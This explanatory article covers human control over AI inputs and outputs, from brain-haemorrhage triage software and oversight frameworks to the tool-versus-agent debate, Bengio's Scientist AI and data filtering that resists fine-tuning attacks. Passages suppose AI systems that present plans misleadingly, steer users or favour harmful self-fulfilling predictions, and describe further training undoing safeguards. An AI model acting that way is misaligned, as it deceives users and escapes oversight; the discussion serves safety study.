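# Human control over the inputs and outputs of AI systems as a safeguard against unintended harm

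## Where people can decide what goes into an AI system and what comes out

People can guard against unintended harm from an AI system by deciding which data it receives and what to do with the scores, recommendations, texts or actions it produces. Engineers and psychologists have studied versions of this safeguard for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It now appears in government guidelines, technical standards and laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

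People make some decisions about an AI system's inputs and outputs years before it is used on a real case, and others seconds before an output takes effect. A hospital system that reads head scans involves most of these decisions.

### A head scan, from training data to treatment

When a doctor in an emergency department sends a patient with a head injury for a CT scan, the scan may wait in a queue behind a dozen routine ones. Bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage) can need immediate treatment, so some hospitals run software that searches new scans for bleeding and alerts a specialist.

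Developers chose the system's training data long before this patient arrived. Several research models for detecting bleeding in the brain were trained on one collection, which the Radiological Society of North America assembled for a 2019 competition with scans from two American institutions and one in Brazil. Sixty annotators from the American Society of Neuroradiology labelled the scans, according to *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*. *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* reports that they marked five types of bleeding without knowing the patient's age, medical history or earlier examinations. A model trained on those labels therefore reproduces judgements that experts made from the image alone, whereas the clinician at the bedside knows much more about the patient. Commercial developers may disclose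 less about their data. The public clearance summary for Brainomix 360 Triage ICH does not give the size of the training set, so a hospital that buys the product cannot use that document to assess the developer's choice of data.

Input data are what a system receives, or collects itself, and uses to produce a particular output. Here, the input is one patient's scan. Input data can be quite unlike training data. *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability* reports on a model trained on the 2019 collection and then tested on scans from another hospital. Haemorrhage was present in 8,889 of the 21,784 training examinations (41%) and in 674 of the hospital's 5,965 (11%), presumably because the builders of the collection sought out bleeds, while a hospital scans whichever patients come in.

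People exercise input control when they decide which data a system receives. The manufacturer of Brainomix and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made many of these decisions in writing. The FDA's July 2023 clearance, which Innolitics republishes, covers scans of adults taken without contrast dye on GE or Philips scanners within 24 hours of the first symptoms (or, if the onset is unclear, of when the patient was last known to be well). It excludes patients who had neurosurgery in the previous six weeks and scans that show tumours, shunts or blurring from movement.

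Those limits still have to be applied to actual patients, and usually no person does this scan by scan. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department that installed a similar tool from Aidoc in 2018. Every relevant scan there goes to the software automatically. People decided this once, when they connected the scanners, rather than for each patient. This is still human control, but a decision made in advance can't account for situations that people didn't foresee.

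Output control consists of choices about when a system produces an output, what form it takes, and what people do with it. The same analysis of a scan could yield a probability, an outlined region, a draft report or a diagnosis. The FDA's *Product Classification* limits this category of software to triage and notification, with no other information from the image analysis. Brainomix therefore sends a specialist a flag for a suspected haemorrhage and a compressed preview. The scan keeps its place in the ordinary reading queue, and the specialist must open the full images on a diagnostic viewer before making any decision about care.

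An AI system's output can take effect without anyone accepting it. In one hospital study summarised in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, the software moved suspicious scans up the reading list without the radiologists' knowledge. They kept full authority over every diagnosis but had no control over the order in which they read the scans. Among non-urgent examinations that the software flagged, the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19.

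A person who sees the output is a reviewer, and their decision to reject or change it is an override. Reviewers can have many errors to catch. In its clearance test on 341 scans, Brainomix flagged 89% of the scans with haemorrhage and correctly left 91% of the others unflagged. Applied to 1,000 patients with the 11% rate of bleeding found above, those rates would give about 101 correct flags, 12 missed haemorrhages and 77 false alarms, so more than four in ten flags would be wrong. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the rates come from different hospitals.

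*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Of these, 51% agreed that they trusted the software when it matched their own reading, and 3% when it conflicted with their first impression. Taken at face value, this suggests that their trust was largely limited to outputs that would not change their reading. They may act differently when reviewing scans, since reviewers also tend to follow automated outputs against the evidence, which researchers call automation bias.

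After acceptance, the specialist and the treating physician discuss the case and decide whether to operate, give a drug, scan again or wait. The software has no part in that decision, though it may have determined how early they talked.

### Who holds which stage

Human factors researchers have a standard way of dividing up such a chain. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. They argue that this choice deserves care because automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them.

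| Stage | In haemorrhage triage | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Forwarding the scan to the software | Machine, under a rule that people set |
| Analysing it | Searching the images for bleeding | Machine, and separately the radiologist |
| Choosing an action | Ordering the reading list; deciding on treatment | Machine for the list, clinicians for the treatment |
| Carrying it out | Sending the alert; treating the patient | Machine for the alert, clinicians for the treatment |

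A person can thus control the last stage while the machine controls the first. A medical infusion pump reverses this split, since a nurse reads the chart and sets the dose, and the pump delivers it. Neither division is safer in general. But a clinician who controls only the last stage depends on what the earlier stages pass along. If the software misses a haemorrhage, the scan reaches the clinician unmarked, like a healthy one.

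For the choice of action, Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-point scale that runs from no computer assistance to a computer that acts and ignores the human. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. This keeps a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act before an output takes effect. At level six, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. This puts the human "on the loop", meaning that the system proceeds unless a supervising person intervenes. If the person is asleep, distracted or overloaded, an in-the-loop system stops, while an on-the-loop system continues.

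A third term, human in command, refers to deciding whether to use the system at all, and where and for what. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* of 2019 list all three approaches as ways to ensure proper oversight. A single hospital can use all of them. A clinician who must read the full scan before treating is in the loop for treatment. A radiologist who is free to depart from the software's reading order is on the loop for the queue. A committee that restricts the tool to certain patient groups is in command. Saying that a system "has a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless the decision is also specified.

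### Control and oversight

Policy documents use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that this is harmful because an organisation can claim to meet a requirement without anyone knowing what it did. The paper draws on the literature on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

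In AI, control covers the operational measures that people set up beforehand or use while the system runs to prevent a failure. Oversight covers policy, governance and review after the event, which aim to detect failures, repair them or give someone a reason to avoid the next one. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision". The hospital exercises control when its network blocks scans from an untested scanner, and oversight when a senior radiologist reviews last month's missed haemorrhages.

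Control and oversight have different prerequisites. Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough in the moment. Oversight requires a way to detect that something went wrong, and if it is also meant to put things right, the harm must still be reversible. Banks can often rely on review after the fact because they can cancel a fraudulent transfer if they discover it in time. A monthly audit that uncovers a missed haemorrhage comes too late to reverse the harm to that patient, although it may protect a later one. Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm also depends on control, because whoever detects a problem must be able to stop the system.

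Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary between control and oversight depends partly on how one defines the system. Their example is an automated production line with human inspectors at the end. A manager may describe the inspectors as oversight of the line, or as humans in the loop of a single system that includes them. The inspectors reject the same items either way, but Manheim and Homewood think the description matters because it affects how the organisation manages the system. The categories also do not correspond neatly to the periods before and after deployment. They class red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its release, as oversight. The distinction is most useful for asking whether the person in a particular arrangement can stop the harm or will only learn of it.

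### Three levels of ambition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader definition, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the work to someone, trained them and given them a place in its structure. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so a reviewer who signs every output but prevents no harm is not providing effective oversight.

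This definition includes much of what Manheim and Homewood would call control. If a radiologist corrects an erroneous report before it leaves the department, they would call that control, while Gaube and colleagues would call it real-time oversight. Earlier research also uses the wider sense more often.

Gaube and her co-authors use the example of a head-scan tool like the one described above. They place the clinicians who use the tool in a "task layer". The surrounding oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance. One person may fill several of these roles. For example, a radiologist might use the tool, override a wrong flag, and report the pattern the next day to the people who can retrain the tool.

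The least demanding aim of oversight is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the haemorrhage software stops working, for example, radiologists return to reading scans in order of arrival, provided they know it has stopped.

Detecting errors is harder. The reviewer has to find inadequate outputs while the system appears to be working, and decide whether to override them. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they correct, and their false override rate is the share of correct outputs they change to wrong ones. Among the 1,000 patients above, the software was wrong 89 times and right 911 times. A reviewer with a catch rate of 90% and a false override rate of 10% would correct about 80 errors but add about 91 new ones. If the hospital counted every error equally, it would do better to leave the outputs alone. In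 practice it would give more weight to a missed bleed, which is far more harmful than a false alarm. Still, when a system is right most of the time, even a modest false override rate can add as many errors as a high catch rate removes.

The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person corrects the errors, leaves the good outputs alone, and the pair performs better than either would alone. This is possible when the two make different mistakes. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, the software found 92% of haemorrhages and general radiologists found 88%, while the radiologists correctly cleared 98% of the healthy scans and the software cleared 96%. Each was better at one task, but separate scores cannot establish that the combination works. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* provides more direct evidence. Among 682 trauma patients,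 98 of whom had a haemorrhage, junior radiologists combined with the software did better than the radiologists or the software alone. When the FDA cleared Brainomix, nobody had compared clinicians reading scans with and without its help. The clearance was based on the accuracy of the software alone.

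## Why human decisions at both ends should reduce harm

The case for human control at both ends of an AI system has four premises:

1. Some harm occurs because a system works from unsuitable data, such as a scan blurred by movement.
2. Some harm occurs because a person acts on a wrong output, or because the output takes effect by itself.
3. A person can keep the unsuitable data out, and can stop the wrong output before it does damage.
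4. In doing so, the person prevents more harm than they cause.

If all four hold, a system with people at both ends will do less harm than the same system alone. Few would dispute that bad data and wrong outputs cause harm, but there are doubts about how much people can do about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, relay critics' objection that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and organisations then appoint those same fallible experts to supervise them. This complicates the argument but doesn't defeat it, because someone who makes more mistakes than a machine can still catch some of the machine's mistakes, provided they are in a position to notice them and act.

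### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions and hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person overseeing the system meets all of them.

The person needs the power to intervene, which the paper calls causal power. How much power they need depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions committee may only need to be free to disregard a system's ranking of applicants. If the stop button is broken, or an organisation ignores its reviewers by default, the person has what the paper calls a "pseudo-option".

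Power is of little use without understanding (epistemic access). A reviewer must know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The radiologists who were unaware that software was reordering their reading list had no power over the queue and did not know there was anything to correct.

Self-control means the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. An exhausted or drunk reviewer may lack it, and so may a healthy one whose work is too dull. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles for so long without incident that any normal person's mind would wander. A split-second reaction can still count as self-controlled, as when a worker hits the stop button just in time to keep a robot from injuring a colleague.

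Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist reviewer of university applications could have power, understanding and self-control, and use all three to reject well-ranked applicants of colour. Organisations have limited means of ensuring good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill will, although satisfying work might make suitable intentions more likely.

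The conditions can affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing a drone and found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. These are self-reports, so they do not establish that participants without a choice knew less. But if people stop trying to understand what they cannot change, an organisation that limits a reviewer's power may also lose some of the reviewer's understanding.

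The four conditions are more useful for finding out why a particular arrangement failed than for predicting whether oversight will work. Sterz and colleagues say that a person has enough understanding when they know enough to achieve their objectives, which is nearly circular. They deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" vague because different settings demand different amounts, but they don't say how much is enough in any of them.

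One reason we might want people at both ends is that each has something the other lacks. Whoever decides which scans go to the haemorrhage-detection software has plenty of power and time but knows nothing about the individual patient. The clinician who receives the alert knows the patient but has little time and usually can't repair the data the software has already used.

The condition of understanding also implies that the person's errors must differ from the machine's. If both go wrong in the same cases, the reviewer will approve every error. The simplest cause is that both rely on the same evidence. If a patient's file contains someone else's scan, for example, the software and the radiologist may both read the scan correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the patient.

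An error in the machine's output can also mislead the person reviewing it. Sterz and colleagues describe a judge who sees a high reoffending risk score for a defendant. The score acts as an anchor that pulls the judge's later judgements towards it, and the judge tends to notice the facts that fit. One remedy is to withhold the output until the judge has formed an opinion. Another is to make people think about the case for a while before deciding, which seems to reduce the effect somewhat but also makes them like the system less.

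Sometimes people become less attentive because the system has been reliable. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, refer to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. They also examine the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing its operator to do anything. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and the operator had looked down about half a second before the detection. These failures were probably not independent, since a long stretch in which nothing goes wrong gives people a reason to stop watching.

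### How many errors remain

The arithmetic for the head scans in the previous section has a general form. Let e be the share of cases in which the system errs, c the reviewer's catch rate and f their false override rate. After review, the share of cases that are still wrong is:

remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term represents the system's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second represents correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if f is smaller than c × e/(1 − e). For the head-scan reviewer, a false override rate of about 8.8% would have left the number of errors unchanged, and their actual rate was slightly higher, at 10%.

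Suppose, as an invented example, that a system assesses 1,000 applications for housing support, 100 of which contain wrong income figures. It makes errors in 30 of those 100 and in 18 of the other 900, for a total of 48. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs misses about 19 errors and adds about 10, which leaves about 29. With these numbers, if the reviewer wrongly overrode more than about 3% of the correct outputs, the office would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer.

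Now suppose the office checks income figures before the system uses them and corrects half of the faulty ones. The system then errs in 34 cases, and the same reviewer reduces the errors to about 23.

These results assume the reviewer is equally likely to catch every kind of error. But a reviewer who sees the same wrong income figure the system used has little reason to question the result. If they catch only 20% of the errors caused by faulty data, but still 60% of the rest, their overall catch rate falls to 35%.

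| Applications with faulty data | Errors without review | Errors if the reviewer catches 60% of every kind | Errors if the reviewer catches 20% of those caused by faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | about 29 | about 41 |
| 50 | 34 | about 23 | about 29 |

Checking the data prevents 14 errors when nobody reviews the outputs. It prevents only 5 or 6 when a good reviewer would have caught many of them anyway, and 11 or 12 when the same data misleads the reviewer. Input control and output control therefore partly substitute for each other, and an organisation gains most from checking its inputs where its reviewers have no independent source of information. In this example, combining a data check with a reviewer who relies on the same data works no better than having only a reviewer who can spot faulty data.

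More accurate systems are harder to improve by review. If the system erred in only 0.5% of cases, a reviewer with the same 60% catch rate would have to keep their false override rate below 0.3% to correct more errors than they introduced. A reviewer who reduced errors in an early version of a product may therefore add them in a later one, even if their own performance has not changed.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, which is seldom right. If each error the housing reviewer corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, the break-even false override rate rises from 3% to about 30%. The formula also leaves out delay and the cost of the reviewer's time. It assumes that the office can correct faulty data, but often the office can only exclude the affected cases, which somebody must still decide by other means.

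### Whether more exchange is safer

The housing reviewer acts once, after the system has finished. Chiodo and colleagues compare this arrangement with others using a model from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a machine can solve. In that theory, a machine can be given access to an "oracle", an outside source that answers questions the machine can't settle by itself. In their model, the person is the oracle. They count a question to the person only if the answer can change which results are still possible. A request for permission to continue doesn't count, because refusing it only leaves the system with no result.

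They illustrate three arrangements with a program that plans car journeys. In the most limited one, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the program proposes a single route, which the driver can only accept or reject. In the next, the program offers several routes, with labels such as fastest or most fuel-efficient, and the driver makes one real choice at the end by picking a route.

The fullest arrangement is a repeated exchange between the person and the program. The driver might start by saying they want to visit their sibling. The program asks when they are travelling, does some calculation, asks when they need to arrive, and then asks what they are bringing and who is coming. Earlier answers can determine later questions. The result might be a route, or advice to take the train because traffic is bad, go on another day nearer the sibling's birthday, or stay at home because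 of the weather.

In the usual vocabulary, a person who must approve a computer's action before it happens is in the loop, but by the standard of Chiodo and colleagues that person has the weakest of the three roles. That role is still a safeguard, because stopping a harmful action may be all the situation requires.

Asking many questions doesn't necessarily amount to a full exchange. If the program always asks the same 20 yes-or-no questions, one choice at the end from a list of 2^20 options, or just over a million, could replace them. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent in theory, but that only the questions are of any use to a driver.

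They claim that the arrangements that rely most on human input have the greatest potential for safety. Their mathematical argument is that a machine that may consult a person repeatedly can solve every problem it could solve by consulting the same person once, and some others. They also argue on practical grounds that a person who is consulted often can bring in their own values, notice a problem before the final output, and learn something about the machine's intermediate steps from the questions it asks.

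The mathematics does not establish the claim about safety, because being able to solve more problems doesn't mean making fewer errors on a given problem, and errors are what matter for harm. Chiodo and colleagues don't assume that the person answers correctly, and they acknowledge that a long exchange can tire people, let their biases accumulate and lead the machine to adapt to them in unintended ways. A long exchange can also hide superficial involvement, because a person may answer dozens of questions that barely alter the result.

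If a person answers each of 20 questions wrongly 1% of the time, and any wrong answer spoils the output, about 18% of outputs will be spoiled. The system in the housing example erred in less than 5% of cases with no human help. Assuming that any wrong answer spoils the output is pessimistic, since a later question may reveal an earlier mistake, but the calculation shows that the benefit of each extra question must justify the added risk of error. Chiodo and colleagues do not report an experiment comparing the three arrangements, and they describe their work as overwhelmingly theoretical. The empirical part is a classification of ways in which human involvement fails, which they developed from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI startups between 2020 and 2022 and then checked against the literature.

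The claim is most plausible where the person knows something that the machine doesn't. Nearly all the questions in the journey example are of this kind, because the program has no other way to learn about the luggage or the birthday. The repeated exchange there is largely input control spread over the whole task. Similarly, the haemorrhage software might become safer if it asked whether the patient had undergone neurosurgery in the past six weeks, because its clearance excludes such patients and the image may not be enough to identify them. Asking a busy clinician to confirm every dark patch on the scan would probably add work without adding information.

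More exchange between a person and an AI system also makes it harder to establish afterwards who caused what. When a person makes a single choice at the end, investigators can see what that person chose, but after a long exchange they may have a complete record of the questions and answers and still not know which of them led to the harm. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it as unavoidable.

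### Systems that only answer questions

Some writers have proposed a stronger version of the safeguard for AI that is much more capable than people. Such a system might do irreversible damage before anyone could intervene, so these writers would have it answer questions and leave every action to humans.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He distinguished "tool AI" from "agent AI". Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver who is free to ignore it. He argued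 that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so they can leave the execution out. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to mislead its user, because it would have no goal that deception could serve.

*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, illustrates the appeal of human control with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering. The system comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person who sees both on a screen will reject it at once.

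That reviewer's job is unusually easy because the plan is labelled with its worst consequence. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen questions whether real cases would be so clear. A summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present a plan as favourably as possible. Branwen adds that people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. The catch rate in the formula above could then be lowest for the errors that do the most harm.

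Branwen's main argument is that people will not keep using AI systems only as tools, even if tools are safer. One reason is speed. If a human takes up half the time of each share-trading decision, improving the program cannot more than double the speed of the whole process. A competitor that removes the human avoids this limit. Users also tend to want results rather than advice. For example, they would like to reach their destination without driving.

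Accuracy can also be a reason to remove the human. In Branwen's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they left most of the play to the computer but still improved the results by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The break-even condition implies this result when a system's error rate keeps falling and the human's does not. But chess is a favourable case for removing the human, because everybody agrees on what counts as winning and a lost game harms no one. Where the aims are disputed, a person may contribute something that a lower error rate doesn't measure.

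Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always give advice instead of acting, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, and it can do better when there is something to gain from choosing which data to collect or which experiment to run. Branwen acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. Learning that by trial and error may cause harm. Many of the essay's examples are of "actions" inside the computation, such as concentrating on one part of an image. A system can take such actions and still leave every decision about the outside world to a person. The argument is stronger when the system must gather new information for itself, since people then lose some of their control over its inputs.

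Events have largely supported Branwen's point about commercial pressure. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report that the leading AI companies are concentrating on general-purpose agents and, like Branwen, attribute this partly to competition between companies and between countries. Tools can also become agents without competition. In a comment beneath Karnofsky's post, a system administrator said he routinely writes a program that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. This is consistent with the claim that tools are safer, but it means somebody would have to keep them as tools and give up the advantages of agents. Branwen allows that regulation or fear of disaster might slow or even stop the move to agents.

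A separate objection is that an answer can do harm even if the system never acts, because people act on the answer. For example, Branwen notes that drivers who follow navigation software change the traffic, and that routes chosen to suit each driver individually can make journeys in an area slower overall.

Predictions show the same difficulty more clearly. Suppose that a trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail this month. If it forecasts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it forecasts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. A reviewer who compares forecasts with events will never find an error, because either forecast comes true, even though a forecast of failure causes the bank to fail. The four premises do not cover this kind of harm, which involves neither unsuitable data nor a wrong output.

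Another comment on Karnofsky's post extends the point to very capable systems. If developers build a system to give the answers most likely to be correct, and it can predict how people will react, it may favour self-fulfilling predictions, even if they harm people. It might also steer users towards questions that are easier to answer. Someone replied that a system that aims only to answer the current question correctly would have no reason to influence later ones. This addresses the worry about steering, but not the bank example, where a single answer is enough to bring about the predicted outcome.

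Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors have tried to design a question-answering system that avoids these problems. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The second takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over all the plausible theories. So if two theories fit the evidence equally well and only one implies that a drug is dangerous, the estimate still reflects that danger.

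Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals of its own to be dangerous. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. They aim to eliminate goals and also restrict the system's influence on the world, in case either measure is incomplete. Training is meant to allow only one correct answer to each question, so that the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have.

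They draw a strict line around goals. A classifier that estimates probabilities from its observations has no goal in their sense, but one that deliberately gives one category twice the weight of another has a preference. A hospital wants missed haemorrhages to count for more than false alarms. On this approach, the system would report only the probability of a bleed, and people would decide how high it must be to justify an alert. This cleanly separates the machine's estimate from the human's control over the output, and makes the choice of threshold a visible human decision.

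To guard against self-fulfilling predictions, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on events. A second copy of the system could withhold any answer likely to influence the world in unacceptable ways, such as a forecast that would sway an election. Asking about an imagined world would remove the system's incentive to ruin the bank, but the resulting forecast may be wrong in the real world, where people hear it, and it will be least reliable when they follow it most closely.

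Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody has yet tested whether it would be as safe or as useful as its designers hope. In 2025 they wrote that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow fields and with fairly short theories, and had not yet shown that the methods work at a larger scale. The designers' strongest guarantees apply to a system with unlimited computing power, while a real one would only approximate the correct probabilities. They also disagree with Branwen on whether the best reasoning requires a system that acts. They expect that a Scientist AI could design good experiments from its probability estimates alone, and human scientists could then decide which ones to run.

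Even a successful Scientist AI would remain a tool only as long as people used it as one. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn it into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, having another program carry out the answer, and feeding the result back in. They propose using a copy of the system to screen questions and answers for danger, but they do not think technical measures will be enough, and they also call for laws and international treaties.

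## Choosing what the system is given

Even a system that only answers questions depends on what people give it. Input control begins when someone chooses the data sources, often long before any particular case arises, and ends once someone has recorded what the system received.

### From choosing a source to keeping a record

An organisation starts by choosing its sources. An office that assesses applications for housing support could take income figures from payslips, tax records or the applicants themselves. These figures could all be accurate and still differ, because a payslip covers a few weeks and a tax record covers a year. A good choice of source prevents an error that would otherwise recur across applications, but it doesn't correct mistakes in individual records, such as a payslip that an employer mistyped.

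Someone then has to check that each case falls within the system's intended use, which for Brainomix excludes patients who recently had neurosurgery. This check keeps unsuitable scans away from the software, but the software can still make mistakes on suitable ones.

The next step is to check the input's quality and completeness. Software can often detect a blurred image or an empty field on a form, but it is much harder to notice that nobody asked for important information. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, explain this by separating what machines and people contribute to an input. In their example from emergency care, an algorithm uses health data to predict what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need more. Checking the health record for blank fields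 may not reveal that this information is missing.

Schrills and Franke argue that if either contribution is incomplete, out of date or distorted, everything that follows suffers. They present their model as a way to organise design questions and say that researchers still have to test whether it predicts how people behave.

When a check finds a fault, someone must correct the input or refuse it. A correction helps if it brings in new information, such as a second scan or a letter from an employer. Filling in a missing value with a guess is worse than leaving it blank, because the guess hides the fault from everyone who sees the data later. Refusing the input prevents a bad output, but the patient or applicant still needs a decision.

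Finally, the organisation records which data the system used, where they came from and any changes made to them. These records rarely protect the person whose case is being decided, but without them investigators may be unable to tell whether the data or the system caused an error, and the person affected will struggle to contest it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, record-keeping supports oversight rather than control.

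The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this of organisations that use high-risk systems and control the input data. Even if an organisation does all of it well, the system can produce a wrong output from suitable data, or someone can use a correct output harmfully.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Removing one subject from a finished language model is harder than replacing a blurred hospital scan and running the software again. Developers can train a model to suppress certain knowledge, but a little further training often brings it back. This matters most for open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the published files or monitor what people do with them.

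In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it works better to keep the material out from the start. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models from scratch on what remained. To avoid measuring dangerous knowledge directly, they tested the models with questions about closely related biology that experts had judged harmless.

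Their full filter worked in two stages. First, another language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Training documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then separated the unwanted subjects from ordinary biology in the rest. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. Nobody could read the hundreds of millions of documents in a modern collection, so people controlled the training data by choosing which subjects to exclude and supplying examples.

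O'Brien and colleagues compared a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on all the data with models of the same size trained on filtered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the list of terms flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. For a more lenient version, they added the classifier in the last phase of training, which reduced the share discarded in that phase from about 9% to 5%.

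The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering also lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though less than "circuit breaking", a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

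The advantage of filtering became clearer when the researchers tried to undo the safeguards. They trained the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by methods applied after the initial training. Training on harmless encyclopaedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking quickly, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material.

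O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run several thousand at little extra expense. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. But nobody knows how the effort of assembling truly dangerous material relates to what a model would learn from it.

A filtered model can still use the removed material if someone supplies it later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions with another model's help and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find what its developers removed, although a user with web access could read the same page directly. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the passages,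 but no combination of safeguards in the study withstood both further training and a passage with the answer.

Control over training data therefore works best alongside control over input data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could let trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive biology, and withhold the database from everyone else. Nobody can do this with a model that anyone can download.

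Filtering also seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing abusive behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without abusive and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive. They also added false biology to the training data, which often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by making the models familiar with the test's vocabulary.

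The experiments used small, text-only models that were weaker than other open models of similar size. They are good evidence that filtering can durably keep knowledge of a subject out of a model, but not that it would make a much more capable model safe.

### When police supply the wrong face

The person who chooses an input can also introduce errors. Police can submit a photograph of an unidentified person to face recognition software, which compares it with a database and returns the people who look most similar. Officers are supposed to treat these candidates as leads to investigate.

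In April 2017, a shop camera in New York recorded a person apparently stealing beer. The face was partly hidden and badly pixelated, so a facial recognition search returned no useful matches. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives submitted pictures of Harrelson instead. They picked someone they believed was the suspect from the new list of candidates, and police eventually made an arrest for petty theft.

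That person may have been the thief, but the search couldn't provide much evidence of it, because the software had information only about an actor who one detective thought looked somewhat like the suspect. The failed search had suggested that the original picture was not good enough, and replacing the picture gave the detectives an answer but no more evidence.

The New York police also edited photographs. In presentations on their methods, they described pasting another man's lips over a suspect's open mouth, replacing closed eyes with open ones from the internet, and copying one half of a face to make the other. Detectives sometimes merged photographs of two people who looked alike. They also used software to fill in hidden parts of a face based on the measurements of an average face.

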